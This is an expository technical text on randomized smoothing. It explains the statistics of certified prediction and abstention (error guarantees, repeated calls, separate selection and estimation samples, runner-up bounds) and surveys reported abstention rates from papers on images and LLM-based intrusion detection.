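A system that needs an answer might call PREDICT again each time it abstains. If the top two classes are nearly tied, the loop runs until a rare sample passes the test, and about half of those samples favour the wrong class. The loop therefore returns the wrong class with probability close to one half, even though each call satisfies the error guarantee.

The loop also does badly when the lead is small but real. At 0.51 against 0.49 with 1,000 votes per call, it runs for about 275 calls on average, and the final answer is wrong about 1% of the time, ten times α. With 100 votes per call, it takes about 900 calls, or around 90,000 votes, and is wrong almost 20% of the time. A single call with 100,000 votes would answer 99.9% of the time and would practically never be wrong. The loop does worse because it discards the votes from every abstention, which favour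 A on average, and keeps only the extreme sample that produced an answer.

An operator who plans at most t attempts can restore the guarantee by running each at α/t. Keeping the earlier votes and testing the running total is better still. For example, the operator could test after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 votes, each time at α/3. The total chance of error is still at most α even though the tests share votes, because the union bound does not require independence. At 0.51 against 0.49, this plan answers about 99.7% of the time by the third test, and clear images need only the first 1,000 votes.

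If the number of attempts has no limit, the operator can use α/(k(k + 1)) for attempt k, which gives α/2, α/6, α/12, and so on. The total never exceeds α.

### Sampling until the votes settle the question

A test that stays valid after every vote avoids choosing the looks in advance. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler betting on the votes for A and B. The gambler starts with 1 unit. After N votes, of which a were for A, the gambler puts a share (a + 1)/(N + 2) of the money on A for the next vote and the rest on B. The winning stake doubles and the losing stake is lost. After N votes, the fortune is

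2ᴺ / ((N + 1) · C(N, a)),

with C(N, a) defined as in the binomial formula.

If A and B are equally likely, the game is fair, and the average fortune stays at 1 under any strategy. The chance that the fortune ever reaches 1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, because otherwise the gambler could stop there and make a profit on average. So the procedure can check the fortune after every vote and return the leading class as soon as the fortune reaches 1/α. If one class is more likely, the procedure is even less likely to return the other by mistake.

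The freedom to stop after any vote raises the threshold. At α = 0.001, the leader needs 71 of 100 votes instead of 67, and 572 of 1,000 instead of 553. A unanimous vote passes after 14 votes instead of 11. But the rule stops almost at once on easy inputs and continues as long as needed on hard ones. When the top two classes have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, it stops after roughly 60,000 votes on average. At an exact tie it would usually run forever, so a practical version must abstain after a maximum number of votes. Adding this limit cannot increase the probability of error.

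With K classes, a simple safe version requires a fortune of (K − 1)/α against the runner-up, because any of the K − 1 wrong classes could pass the test at some point. For 1,000 classes, this raises the number of votes needed from 14 to 25 when all votes agree.

*PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) studies this kind of stopping rule for finding the mode, or most likely outcome, of a distribution. It compares pairwise rules, which test the leader against each rival separately, with rules that test the leader against all other classes combined. For many common confidence bounds, the pairwise rules never stop later, whatever the probabilities and the error limit. PREDICT's pairwise test has a similar advantage over the one-half rule when the number of votes is fixed in advance. The pairwise rule built on the paper's own bounds is also asymptotically optimal,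 meaning that no valid rule needs substantially fewer votes as the error limit becomes very small.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences in randomized smoothing. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true value. One can therefore stop sampling at any time, for any reason, and use the current interval.

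The paper tests two versions, one based on betting and one on a union bound (adding up error limits, as in α/(k(k + 1))). The task was to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image, a small photograph from one of ten classes, is certifiably robust at a chosen radius. At radius 0.5, an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 samples on average, compared with 531 for the betting version and 635 for the union bound. At radius 2, the averages were 4,623, 2,130 and 2,670, in the same order. Computing time at radius 0.5 fell from 0.13 seconds to 0.05. These experiments concern certification, but the same guarantee covers a procedure that only returns a class.

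### When a one-sided test is enough

Sood describes a researcher who finds a significant difference between two samples with a two-sided test, then concludes that the sample with the larger value has the larger mean. This conclusion is valid, even though the test was only about whether the means differ. The two-sided p-value is double the one-sided one, and the doubling already corrects for choosing the direction after seeing the data.

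Sood shows that a one-sided test at the full α is valid without the correction if the researcher makes only the slightly weaker claim that the winner's mean is at least as large as the other's. When the means are equal, this claim is true whichever sample wins, so it cannot be an error. When they differ, the wrong sample wins at most half the time, which offsets the factor of two.

When PREDICT has two classes, g(x) exists only if one class is strictly more likely, so a one-sided test would keep the chance of returning a class other than g(x) at or below α. The two-sided test also limits how often PREDICT returns a class at an exact tie, where neither answer is right. With 1,000 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT would return a class at an exact tie in 0.09% of calls, and a one-sided version would do so in 0.17%.

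Hung and Fithian suggest raising the level to α × K/(K − 1). Sood points out that this fails if the claim is that the winner is strictly better than every rival. Suppose two classes tie exactly and the others never get a vote. Every declared winner is then an error, and a continuous version of the standard test already makes such an error with probability exactly α, so raising the level would push the error rate above α. The adjustment remains safe for PREDICT's guarantee about g(x), because that guarantee does not apply at an exact tie.

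With more than two classes in contention, a one-sided test is too lenient. If ten classes are nearly tied, a wrong class leads in up to nine samples out of ten, and the one-sided test could err with probability up to 1.8α. Hung and Fithian note that a one-sided test is also enough when the operator picks the winner from one sample and tests it on an independent second sample, because the test votes then have no part in choosing the direction. But the votes used to pick the winner cannot count in the test.

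### Two misreadings of α

One sentence in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* describes α as a limit on abstention, which is most wrong when the top two classes are nearly tied. When their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, PREDICT with 1,000 votes abstains in 99.6% of calls at α = 0.001 and in about 91% at α = 0.05. The paper's explanation of hypothesis testing correctly treats false answers as the errors to control and extra abstentions as the tradeoff, so the mistake does not affect the method.

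α limits the probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x), so it is also a mistake to treat it as a limit on errors against the true label. Cohen and colleagues call a prediction "correct" if it matches the true label and "accurate" if it matches g(x). On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 10,000 votes, PREDICT returned the wrong label for 30% of images, but nearly all of those answers were accurate, meaning that g was also wrong. The share of inaccurate answers rounded to zero, with g(x) estimated as the top class among 100,000 votes. A prediction can even be correct and inaccurate, if g is wrong about the image and the sampled votes happen to favour the true label.

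An operator who wants to know how often the system mislabels photographs has to test it on labelled photographs. Raising the number of votes or lowering α brings PREDICT closer to g but does not make g more accurate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The binomial calculation assumes that the votes are independent. A common way to violate this assumption is to split the work between two machines that start from the same random seed. Both machines draw the same noise, so the 1,000 votes are 500 votes counted twice. Near a tie, PREDICT would then return a class in about 1.8% of calls instead of 0.09%, and half of those answers would be wrong. The error rate would be about nine times α, but the code would run normally and the counts would look plausible.

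The base classifier f must also stay the same from vote to vote. It may be random, as Cohen and colleagues allow, but each run must make fresh random choices. Some networks can rescale each image using averages over its batch, and in that mode each vote depends on the other noisy copies in the batch. Updating f's weights between votes causes a similar problem, because the votes then come from different classifiers.

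The error guarantee requires the input to be chosen before the noise is drawn. If an attacker knows the noise in advance, for instance because the system uses a fixed seed, the attacker can search for an input on which that noise produces a wrong answer. This is another form of retrying, with new inputs instead of new noise. Drawing fresh, unpredictable noise for every call prevents this search.

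Because α limits the probability of error for each call separately, a limit for a whole test set or for every pixel of an image needs a further calculation. Reusing one set of noise for many inputs doesn't change the limit for each input, as long as the choice of inputs didn't depend on that noise, but the errors then tend to occur together.

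## Certifying with separate selection and estimation samples

PREDICT only has to establish which class leads. CERTIFY also has to compute a radius, which depends on p_A, so it uses one batch of votes to choose the class and a separate batch to estimate p_A.

### The procedure step by step

CERTIFY takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the failure probability α, and the sizes n0 and n of the selection and estimation samples. Cohen and colleagues used n0 = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 in most of their experiments.

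1. Draw n0 noisy copies of x, run f on them, and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
3. Draw n fresh noisy copies, run f on them, and count the votes for the candidate.
4. From this count, compute the one-sided lower confidence bound on the candidate's probability at level α.
5. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

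For the stop sign, where f returns "stop sign" with probability 0.80, the selection sample practically always picks the right class. The estimation sample then contains about 80,000 votes for that class, which gives a lower bound of 0.796 on p_A. At σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.414, compared with 0.421 if p_A were known exactly.

The bound exceeds 1/2 when a fair coin would produce a count at least as high as the candidate's with probability below α. In 100,000 tosses, a fair coin gives 50,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 158.1. A normal draw exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations, here about 489 heads, with probability 0.001. For α = 0.001, the smallest count that meets the condition is 50,490, for which the fair-coin probability is 0.00098. At 50,489 the probability is just above 0.001, so CERTIFY abstains.

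The candidate therefore needs about 50.5% of the estimation votes. Making α a hundred times smaller, at 0.00001, raises the required count only to 50,675. Cohen and colleagues also found that on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the share of images they could certify was not very sensitive to α.

### Why CERTIFY splits the votes

Using the same batch of votes to pick the leading class and estimate its probability tends to bias the estimate upward, because a class is more likely to lead a batch in which it is overrepresented. If two classes are nearly tied, the one that comes out ahead is usually the one whose share of the votes exceeds its true probability.

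Suppose A has probability just above 1/2, B has the rest, and f has a flat boundary between them. The true radius is then almost zero, so any certificate with a noticeable radius is false. With a single batch of 100,000 votes, a false certificate results if either A or B gets at least 50,490 votes. Each event has probability 0.00098 and they cannot both happen, so the total is 0.00196, about 2α. With separate batches, the selection votes fix the candidate before the estimation votes are drawn. A false certificate then results only if that candidate gets at least 50,490 of the estimation votes, which has probability 0.00098 whether the candidate is A or B.

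The failure chance of the single batch cannot rise much above 2α, however many classes there are, because at most two classes can have probabilities near 1/2. The excess over α shrinks quickly as the lead grows. At p_A = 0.501, B is expected to get 49,900 votes and would need 50,490 to be certified. It reaches 50,490 in about one batch in 10,000, so the excess is a tenth of α.

Halving α would also fix the single-batch procedure. The leading class would then need 50,521 votes instead of 50,490, and the stop sign's radius would shrink by less than 0.001. PREDICT's two-sided test includes the same factor of two. The separate selection sample avoids this correction but requires 100 extra votes, 0.1% of the total.

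The proof that a certificate is false with probability at most α takes three steps.

1. Hold the candidate fixed at whatever class the selection sample picked. The estimation votes are independent of that choice, so the candidate's count follows a binomial distribution with its true probability, p.
2. The lower bound is therefore at most p, except with probability α.
3. If the bound is at most p and also exceeds 1/2, then p exceeds 1/2 and the candidate must be the most likely class. Every other class has probability at most 1 − p, which is no more than 1 − bound. The radius theorem, with the bound in place of p_A and 1 − bound in place of p_B, gives σΦ⁻¹(bound).

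The proof does not require the candidate to be the right class, so CERTIFY can allocate all of α to the lower bound and none to the selection step.

### When the selection sample picks the wrong class

Suppose p_A is 0.52 and B has the remaining 0.48. In 100 selection votes, A gets 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A wins outright in about 62% of samples and ties with B in about 7%, so CERTIFY picks A about 65% of the time if it breaks ties at random. With 1,000 selection votes, A gets 520 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. That average is 1.27 standard deviations above an even split, so CERTIFY picks A about 90% of the time.

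When CERTIFY picks B, B gets about 48,000 votes in the estimation sample. It would need 50,490, nearly 16 standard deviations more, so CERTIFY abstains. A wrong pick therefore normally leads to an abstention rather than a false certificate. When CERTIFY picks A, A gets about 52,000 votes and easily passes the threshold.

The table shows how often CERTIFY returns a certificate with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 when all the votes fall on two classes.

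| p_A | Certified, n0 = 100 | Certified, n0 = 1,000 | Typical radius returned | Radius if p_A were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 28% | 33% | 0.003σ | 0.013σ |
| 0.51 | 58% | 74% | 0.013σ | 0.025σ |
| 0.52 | 65% | 90% | 0.038σ | 0.050σ |
| 0.55 | 84% | 99.9% | 0.113σ | 0.126σ |
| 0.60 | 98% | practically always | 0.241σ | 0.253σ |

When p_A is 0.51 or higher, nearly all abstentions happen because the wrong class was picked from the selection sample. At 0.505, abstentions also happen because the estimation sample is too small, since A's expected count of 50,500 barely reaches the threshold.

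Cohen and colleagues justify a small n0 on the grounds that f usually returns the top class on most noisy samples. When the vote is closer, selecting the wrong class loses little, because an input with p_A = 0.52, for example, could have a radius of at most 0.05σ. Raising n0 to 1,000 is still worthwhile for a user who cares about inputs near the boundary, since it adds less than 1% to the number of runs of f.

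Selecting the top class is hardest when a single other class gets all the remaining votes. If p_A is 0.52 and the runner-up's probability is only 0.20, A gets the most votes in a sample of 100 almost every time.

### Running CERTIFY twice

Both samples are random, so a second call on the same input can give a different result. At p_A = 0.52 and n0 = 100, two calls disagree about 45% of the time, with one returning A and the other abstaining. With n0 = 1,000, they still disagree about 18% of the time. Inputs with a clear winner get the same class every time, but the radius changes slightly, with a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the stop sign at σ = 0.5.

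Running CERTIFY ten times and reporting the largest radius can raise the failure chance from α to nearly 10α, or 1% at the usual setting. Each call has its own chance α of overestimating p_A, and the largest radius is the one most likely to be wrong. One call with a million votes uses the same computation better. For the stop sign, it gives a radius of about 0.419, compared with about 0.417 for the best of ten ordinary calls, and keeps the failure chance at α.

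Calling CERTIFY again after each abstention creates the same problem as it does for PREDICT, and the result is worse near a tie. When the boundary is flat and two classes are almost equally likely, any certificate with a noticeable radius is false, whichever class it is for. A loop that stops only when it gets a certificate therefore almost always ends with a false one.

### Abstentions that more votes cannot cure

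CERTIFY uses the one-half rule, so if p_A is at most 1/2, it abstains at any sample size, except for rare errors. On the input with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, a selection sample of 100 votes picks A about 95% of the time, but CERTIFY still abstains.

CERTIFY does not use the estimation sample's votes for other classes. It uses the simpler radius formula, which allows for the possibility that a single rival class has all the probability the candidate does not. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because one runner-up usually does take most of the remaining votes.

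With only two possible outcomes, p_B is exactly 1 − p_A, so using 1 − p_A in place of p_B loses nothing. *Double Down on Defense*, the 2026 paper on perceptual hashes, applies the one-half rule to a two-outcome problem in which a platform stores a reference image and checks whether a new upload is a near-copy of it. The method adds fresh noise to both images many times, and each comparison is a vote for "match" or "non-match". Unless the two outcomes are exactly tied, one has probability above 1/2, and enough votes will identify it.

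The certificate covers changes to the uploaded image, since an attacker cannot alter the stored reference. Across eight hashing systems, the average radius was about 0.25 with smoothing alone. It rose to about 0.30 when the method also slightly altered each image before publication to move it away from the matching boundary. Seven of the eight systems had the same average radius to four decimal places, which suggests that nearly all the votes agreed and that the number of votes limited the radius.

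### Bounding the runner-up separately

For inputs with several competing classes, the remedy is to return to the full radius formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), with a lower confidence bound on p_A and an upper confidence bound on p_B. With k votes out of n, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at level α/2 is the (1 − α/2)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Each bound fails with probability at most α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α.

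*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) gives this procedure, with a bound at α/2 for the predicted class and another for the class with the second-highest count.

If the class probabilities were known to be exactly 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the radius would be 0.199σ. With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.445 and the upper bound on p_B is about 0.305, which reduces the radius to 0.186σ.

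Separate bounds can also help when p_A is above 1/2. For the stop sign, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, they raise the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.414 to 0.462. If B instead had all of the remaining 0.20, separate bounds would lower the radius by about 0.0004, because each bound gets only half of α.

The radius theorem requires the upper bound to cover every class other than the candidate, which on ImageNet means 999 classes. Liang also describes a more cautious version that uses a stricter bound for each class, at level α/m for m classes. With 1,000 classes, this lowers the radius in the three-class example from 0.186σ to 0.180σ.

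The correction is unnecessary if the upper bound uses the highest count among the other classes in the estimation sample. Let B be the other class with the highest true probability, p_B. A bound computed from B's count would fall below p_B with probability at most α/2. The highest count is at least as large as B's, and a larger count gives a larger bound, so a bound computed from the highest count also falls below p_B with probability at most α/2.

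The procedure must not use the selection sample to decide which rival to bound. Choosing the wrong runner-up can produce a false certificate, whereas choosing the wrong winner normally leads to an abstention. Suppose classes A, B and C have probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With 100 selection votes, C finishes ahead of B about a quarter of the time. If the procedure then bounded only C's probability, its upper bound would be about 0.255, below the true p_B of 0.30. It would certify a radius of 0.26σ, but the true probabilities give only 0.199σ.

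### Testing for the winner and the runner-up first

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) guards against this mistake with the pairwise test that PREDICT uses. Its procedure has four steps.

1. Draw 1,000 selection votes and run the pairwise test on the two highest counts. If it fails, abstain.
2. Run the same test on the second and third counts. If it passes, the class in second place becomes the named runner-up.
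3. Draw 100,000 fresh votes. If there is a named runner-up, compute a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up, each at α/2, and use the full radius formula.
4. If there is no named runner-up, or if the two bounds add up to more than 1, fall back on the one-half rule at the full α.

They used 1,000 selection votes instead of 100 so that the second test would pass often enough, and it passed in about 30% of cases. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the noisy copies of an image fell into several classes more often with 1,000 votes, and they took this as evidence that the one-half rule wastes information. But the share of images they could certify rose only slightly. This fits the observation of Cohen and colleagues, because 1,000 votes can include several minor classes even if one runner-up gets nearly all the votes that the winner does not.

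The two tests also cause abstentions that plain CERTIFY would avoid. At p_A = 0.52 and p_B = 0.48, the test on the two highest counts fails in about 98% of calls with 1,000 votes, and the method abstains. CERTIFY with the same selection sample abstains in only about 10% of calls.

The method also usually fails on the three-class example it seems designed for. The winner's test nearly always passes at 0.45 against 0.30, but the runner-up's expected lead over third place is only 50 votes, and passing the test takes about 80. With the two-sided test, the method therefore names a runner-up in roughly one call in nine. Otherwise it falls back on the one-half rule and abstains.

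The paper's proof also has a gap. It accounts for the chance that one of the two final bounds fails, which is at most α, but not for the chance that the second test selects the wrong runner-up, which can add up to another α to the total failure probability. The actual excess is probably smaller, because the test rarely confuses two classes whose probabilities are far apart, and confusing two that are close changes the radius very little.

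Computing the upper bound from the highest rival count in the estimation sample closes this gap without either test. In the three-class example, this method would return a certificate in nearly every call with 1,000 selection votes.

Däubener and colleagues describe CERTIFY as running the pairwise test on its selection votes. In the original procedure, however, the selection step just picks the class with the most votes, and the only check is whether the lower bound exceeds 1/2.

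### An abstention test between selection and certification

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) describe a more general three-step scheme in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*. They study models that produce many outputs from one input, such as a label for every pixel, but the scheme also applies to a single output.

1. A small sample gives a candidate class.
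2. A new sample tests whether the candidate is really the smoothed classifier's answer, with error level α₁. If the test fails, the procedure abstains or tries another candidate.
3. A final sample estimates the quantities that the certificate needs, with error level α₂.

If steps 2 and 3 have error levels α₁ and α₂, the total chance of failure is at most α₁ + α₂. An operator who wants a total of at most 0.001 could set each level to 0.0005.

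Schuchardt and colleagues note that steps 2 and 3 can use the same votes. The simplest way is to compute the certificate and check whether it covers x itself, a perturbation of size zero. For the one-half rule, this means checking that the lower bound exceeds 1/2, so CERTIFY is the scheme with steps 2 and 3 merged. Both conclusions then depend only on the lower bound not exceeding the candidate's true probability, so the chance that either is wrong is at most α.

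The guarantee no longer holds as stated if the votes from step 1 are reused for estimation, because they decided which class to examine. Suppose a programmer adds the 100 selection votes to the 100,000 estimation votes and treats the total as one fresh sample. Near a two-way tie, the candidate starts with an advantage of about four votes on average, and the failure chance at the tie rises from α to about 1.08α. The increase is small because the selection sample is small. If the two samples were the same size, the failure chance would be almost 2α, because a class with enough of the combined votes to be certified would nearly always have won the selection sample too. Computing the bound at α/2 makes it safe to pool all the votes.

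If the operator tries another candidate after a failed test, up to t candidates in total, each test and its certificate need to use α/t. At p_A = 0.52 and n0 = 100, a second attempt with a fresh selection sample would raise the share of calls that return a certificate from 65% to about 88%. Raising n0 to 1,000 instead gives about 90% and needs only one estimation sample.

An operator can also abstain early based on the selection votes without changing α, because a rule that only turns possible answers into abstentions cannot create a false certificate. For example, an operator who uses the one-half rule could abstain whenever the candidate gets fewer than 30 of the 100 selection votes. A class with probability above 1/2 gets fewer than 30 votes less than once in 60,000 selection samples of 100, so the operator would lose almost no certificates. On ImageNet, each early abstention would save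 nearly all of the 110 seconds that a full certification took Cohen and colleagues.

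## How often smoothed classifiers abstain, and what heavy noise does

The chance of abstention on one input follows from its class probabilities and the number of votes. The abstention rate over a test set also depends on how many inputs have two leading classes with nearly equal probabilities, which can be found only by experiment.

### The first measurements

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

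| Votes per image | Right label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

One sentence in their appendix gives the abstention rate at 10,000 votes as 4%, but the main text and the appendix's table both give 1%. The sentence is probably a mistake, since 4% is the table's figure for 1,000 votes.

Each tenfold increase in votes cut the abstention rate to about a third. The smallest lead that PREDICT can detect shrinks by a similar factor, 1/√10. This is consistent with a test set in which small leads of every size are about equally common. If the pattern continued, 100,000 votes would reduce the abstention rate to about 0.4% of images.

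Most of the abstentions at 100 votes fell on images that g gets wrong. Going from 100 votes to 10,000 reduced abstention by 11 percentage points, of which about 4 became correct labels and 7 became incorrect ones. On these close calls, g was wrong nearly two thirds of the time, compared with about 30% over all images. Using 100 votes instead of 10,000 makes each prediction a hundred times faster but lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

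These rates apply to ordinary test images. An attacker who alters the input can make PREDICT abstain far more often.

### How heavier noise changes the vote

For a given p_A, the certified radius is proportional to σ, so certifying large radii requires heavy noise. Heavy noise also brings p_A closer to 1/2. In the simplest case, where f has a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from x, p_A is Φ(0.1/σ), which is 0.66 at σ = 0.25 and 0.54 at σ = 1.0, although the true radius is 0.1 in both cases. With 1,000 estimation votes, CERTIFY needs 55% of them for the candidate, so it would nearly always certify this input at σ = 0.25 and usually abstain at σ = 1.0.

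With a flat boundary, p_A never falls below 1/2, but it can when the region that f assigns to class A is bounded. Suppose the input x is a single number, equal to 0, and f returns A between −1 and 1 and another class elsewhere. Then p_A is 0.95 at σ = 0.5, 0.68 at σ = 1 and 0.38 at σ = 2. At σ = 2 most noisy copies fall outside the region, so g itself returns the other class.

With many classes, heavy noise also spreads the votes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a larger σ lets the noisy copies reach more classes, which lowers every class probability. The most likely class may then have less than half the votes, in which case CERTIFY abstains.

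Heavy noise affects bounded regions most. Súkeník and colleagues restate a result by Mohapatra and colleagues that if a class occupies a single region that fits inside a ball of radius r, the smoothed classifier stops returning that class anywhere once σ reaches r√(K/d), where K is the number of classes and d the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 3,072 input values, a region of radius 10 disappears by σ = 0.57. The effect varies by class. In experiments that Súkeník and colleagues cite, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.0.

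The base classifier also makes more mistakes as the noise grows. Training it on noisy images helps, but heavy noise destroys detail that training cannot recover.

How much of an image heavy noise destroys depends on the resolution. Cohen and colleagues show that averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise level, so a larger image tolerates heavier noise. Similarly, shrinking a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph to the 32 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, by averaging seven-by-seven blocks, reduces σ = 1.0 to about 0.14. The same σ is therefore much harsher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

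### Abstention rates at σ = 0.5 and 1.0

Súkeník and colleagues split the results of the 2019 method into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They do not name the dataset in their table, but the accuracies are within about two points of those that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

| σ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 16.6% | 8.6% |
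| 0.50 | 65.2% | 18.2% | 16.6% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 29.0% |

Accuracy falls by 34 points between the lightest and the heaviest noise. More abstentions account for 25 of those points, and more wrong answers account for the other 9. At σ = 1.0, the procedure abstains more often than it answers wrongly.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists certification abstention rates on CIFAR-10 for the best 2019 model at each radius: 8.0% at radius 0.25, 15.2% at radii 0.5 and 0.75, and 29.5% at radius 1.0 and above. The table gives no noise levels, but the three rates are close to those above for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the noise levels that perform best at those radii.

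These rates are for certification. The paper notes that prediction tends to abstain less, probably because certification's one-half rule is stricter than prediction's pairwise test. If the estimation samples had the usual 100,000 votes, very few of these abstentions could be due to a shortage of votes.

The rate also depends on how f was trained. The same paper trained base classifiers on inputs altered to mislead the smoothed classifier, with noise added. Its best models abstained on 1.7% of images at radius 0.25, 5.8% at radius 1.0 and 13.2% at radius 2.0, compared with 8.0%, 29.5% and 29.5% for the 2019 models. Each figure is for the best model of its kind at that radius, so the models compared may use different noise levels. The comparison still shows that the 29% at σ = 1.0 depends on the 2019 networks as well as on the noise.

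For ImageNet at heavier noise, papers usually report accuracy at radius 0, which counts abstentions as errors. Cohen and colleagues report 67%, 57% and 44% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. *DiffSmooth* (2023) reports 66.4%, 56.8% and 43.6% for the same type of network with ordinary training on noise. The classifiers therefore fail on about 56% of images at σ = 1.0, but these figures don't show how many of those failures are abstentions.

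### Denoisers and ensembles

Newer methods often leave the classifier unchanged and remove noise from its input. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then runs an ordinary classifier on the result. Together the two networks act as the base classifier f. The ImageNet version combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images.

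Each vote takes a lot of computation with such a large f, so the paper drew 10,000 votes per ImageNet image, compared with 100,000 in the 2019 experiments. At α = 0.001, the smaller sample raises the share of votes CERTIFY requires only from 50.5% to about 51.6%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which adapts the classifier to the traces a denoiser leaves in an image, also used 10,000 votes and certified only 100 ImageNet images. If 5 of 100 images ended in abstention, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 11%, so a test of that size can detect only large differences in abstention.

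Most results for denoisers are reported as certified accuracy, which counts an abstention as a wrong answer. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives more direct evidence about abstention. Its denoiser is random, so the same noisy copy can produce different clean images. The method can denoise each copy five times, classify all five results, and count the majority class as one vote. At σ = 1.5 on ImageNet, this extra voting turned abstentions into certificates far more often than it turned correct answers into wrong ones.

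Suppose, for example, that there are two classes, and that a single denoising leads to class A with probability 0.7 on 60% of noisy copies and 0.2 on the other 40%. Then p_A is 0.50 and CERTIFY abstains. A majority vote over five denoisings of each copy raises the 0.7 to 0.84 and lowers the 0.2 to 0.06, which gives a p_A of about 0.525. The vote reduces the randomness from the denoiser, but it cannot change which class is favoured on a given noisy copy.

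Ensembles reduce a different source of variation, the differences between trained networks. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) runs several networks on each noisy copy and combines their outputs into one vote, for example by averaging the class scores. It tested ensembles of up to ten networks on CIFAR-10 and also tried ensembles of denoisers. Ensembles usually did clearly better than single networks, though an ensemble of networks of unequal strength could do worse than its strongest network.

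The gain comes from a steadier score. Suppose that A's score minus its rival's varies across noisy copies with mean m and standard deviation s, following a normal distribution. Then p_A = Φ(m/s). If k such networks vary with correlation ρ, averaging their scores leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

Averaging ten networks with ρ = 0.4 multiplies the variance by 0.46, which raises a p_A of 0.60 to about 0.65. With three classes, averaging can also prevent abstentions that no number of votes would prevent. If p_A is 0.45, the other two classes have 0.275 each, and the scores vary independently, p_A rises to about 0.51. If the mean gap is negative, however, averaging makes the wrong class win by more.

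An ensemble is an inefficient fix for inputs on which the classifier abstains only because it has too few votes. Near a two-way tie, the number of votes needed is proportional to the variance, so the ensemble needs 46% as many votes as a single network. But each vote takes ten network runs, so the total number of runs is 4.6 times as high. Even if the networks were independent, the ensemble would need as many runs as a single network. The ensemble's advantage is that it raises p_A, which lengthens certified radii and can lift a class's probability above one half.

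### Uniform and targeted noise in intrusion detection

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured abstention on network traffic. An intrusion detection system classifies each connection as normal or as a type of attack. Each connection is a list of numbers, such as packet counts and port numbers. Li's system writes these numbers into a text prompt, and a language model fine-tuned on labelled traffic names the class. The study used two 8-billion-parameter models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

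An attacker can choose some of these features, such as the destination port and the sizes of the packets it sends, but not others, such as how many bytes the server returns. Li compared uniform noise, which changes every feature, with targeted noise, which changes only the features the attacker controls, both at σ = 0.25. The certificate for targeted noise covers only changes to those features. Both methods used the same models, which were fine-tuned on one clean copy of each training example and two copies with targeted noise.

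Each vote required a run of a language model, so Li used only 20 selection votes and 200 estimation votes, at α = 0.001. The test sets held up to 40 connections per class, or 120 to 168 per dataset. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.05.

| Dataset and model | Abstained, targeted | Abstained, uniform | Certified accuracy, targeted | Certified accuracy, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 8% | 68% | 76% | 4% |
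| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14% | 44% | 68% | 22% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 3% | 15% | 82% | 33% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 78% | 76% | 4% | 5% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 9% |

The contrast of 44–68% against 8–14% comes from CIC-IDS-2018 alone. For LLaMA3 on that dataset, the abstention rates differ by 60 points and the certified accuracies by 72, and Li concludes that abstention accounts for most of the gap. It accounts for at most 60 points, because some of the extra abstentions might otherwise have been wrong answers. By the same arithmetic, abstention explains at most 30 of the 46 points for Qwen3, and at most 12 of 48 for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021. With uniform noise, LLaMA3 answered on 85% of the HIKARI-2021 connections but certified only 33% correctly, which is what guessing among three classes would achieve. Most of the loss on that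 dataset came from wrong answers or from radii below 0.05.

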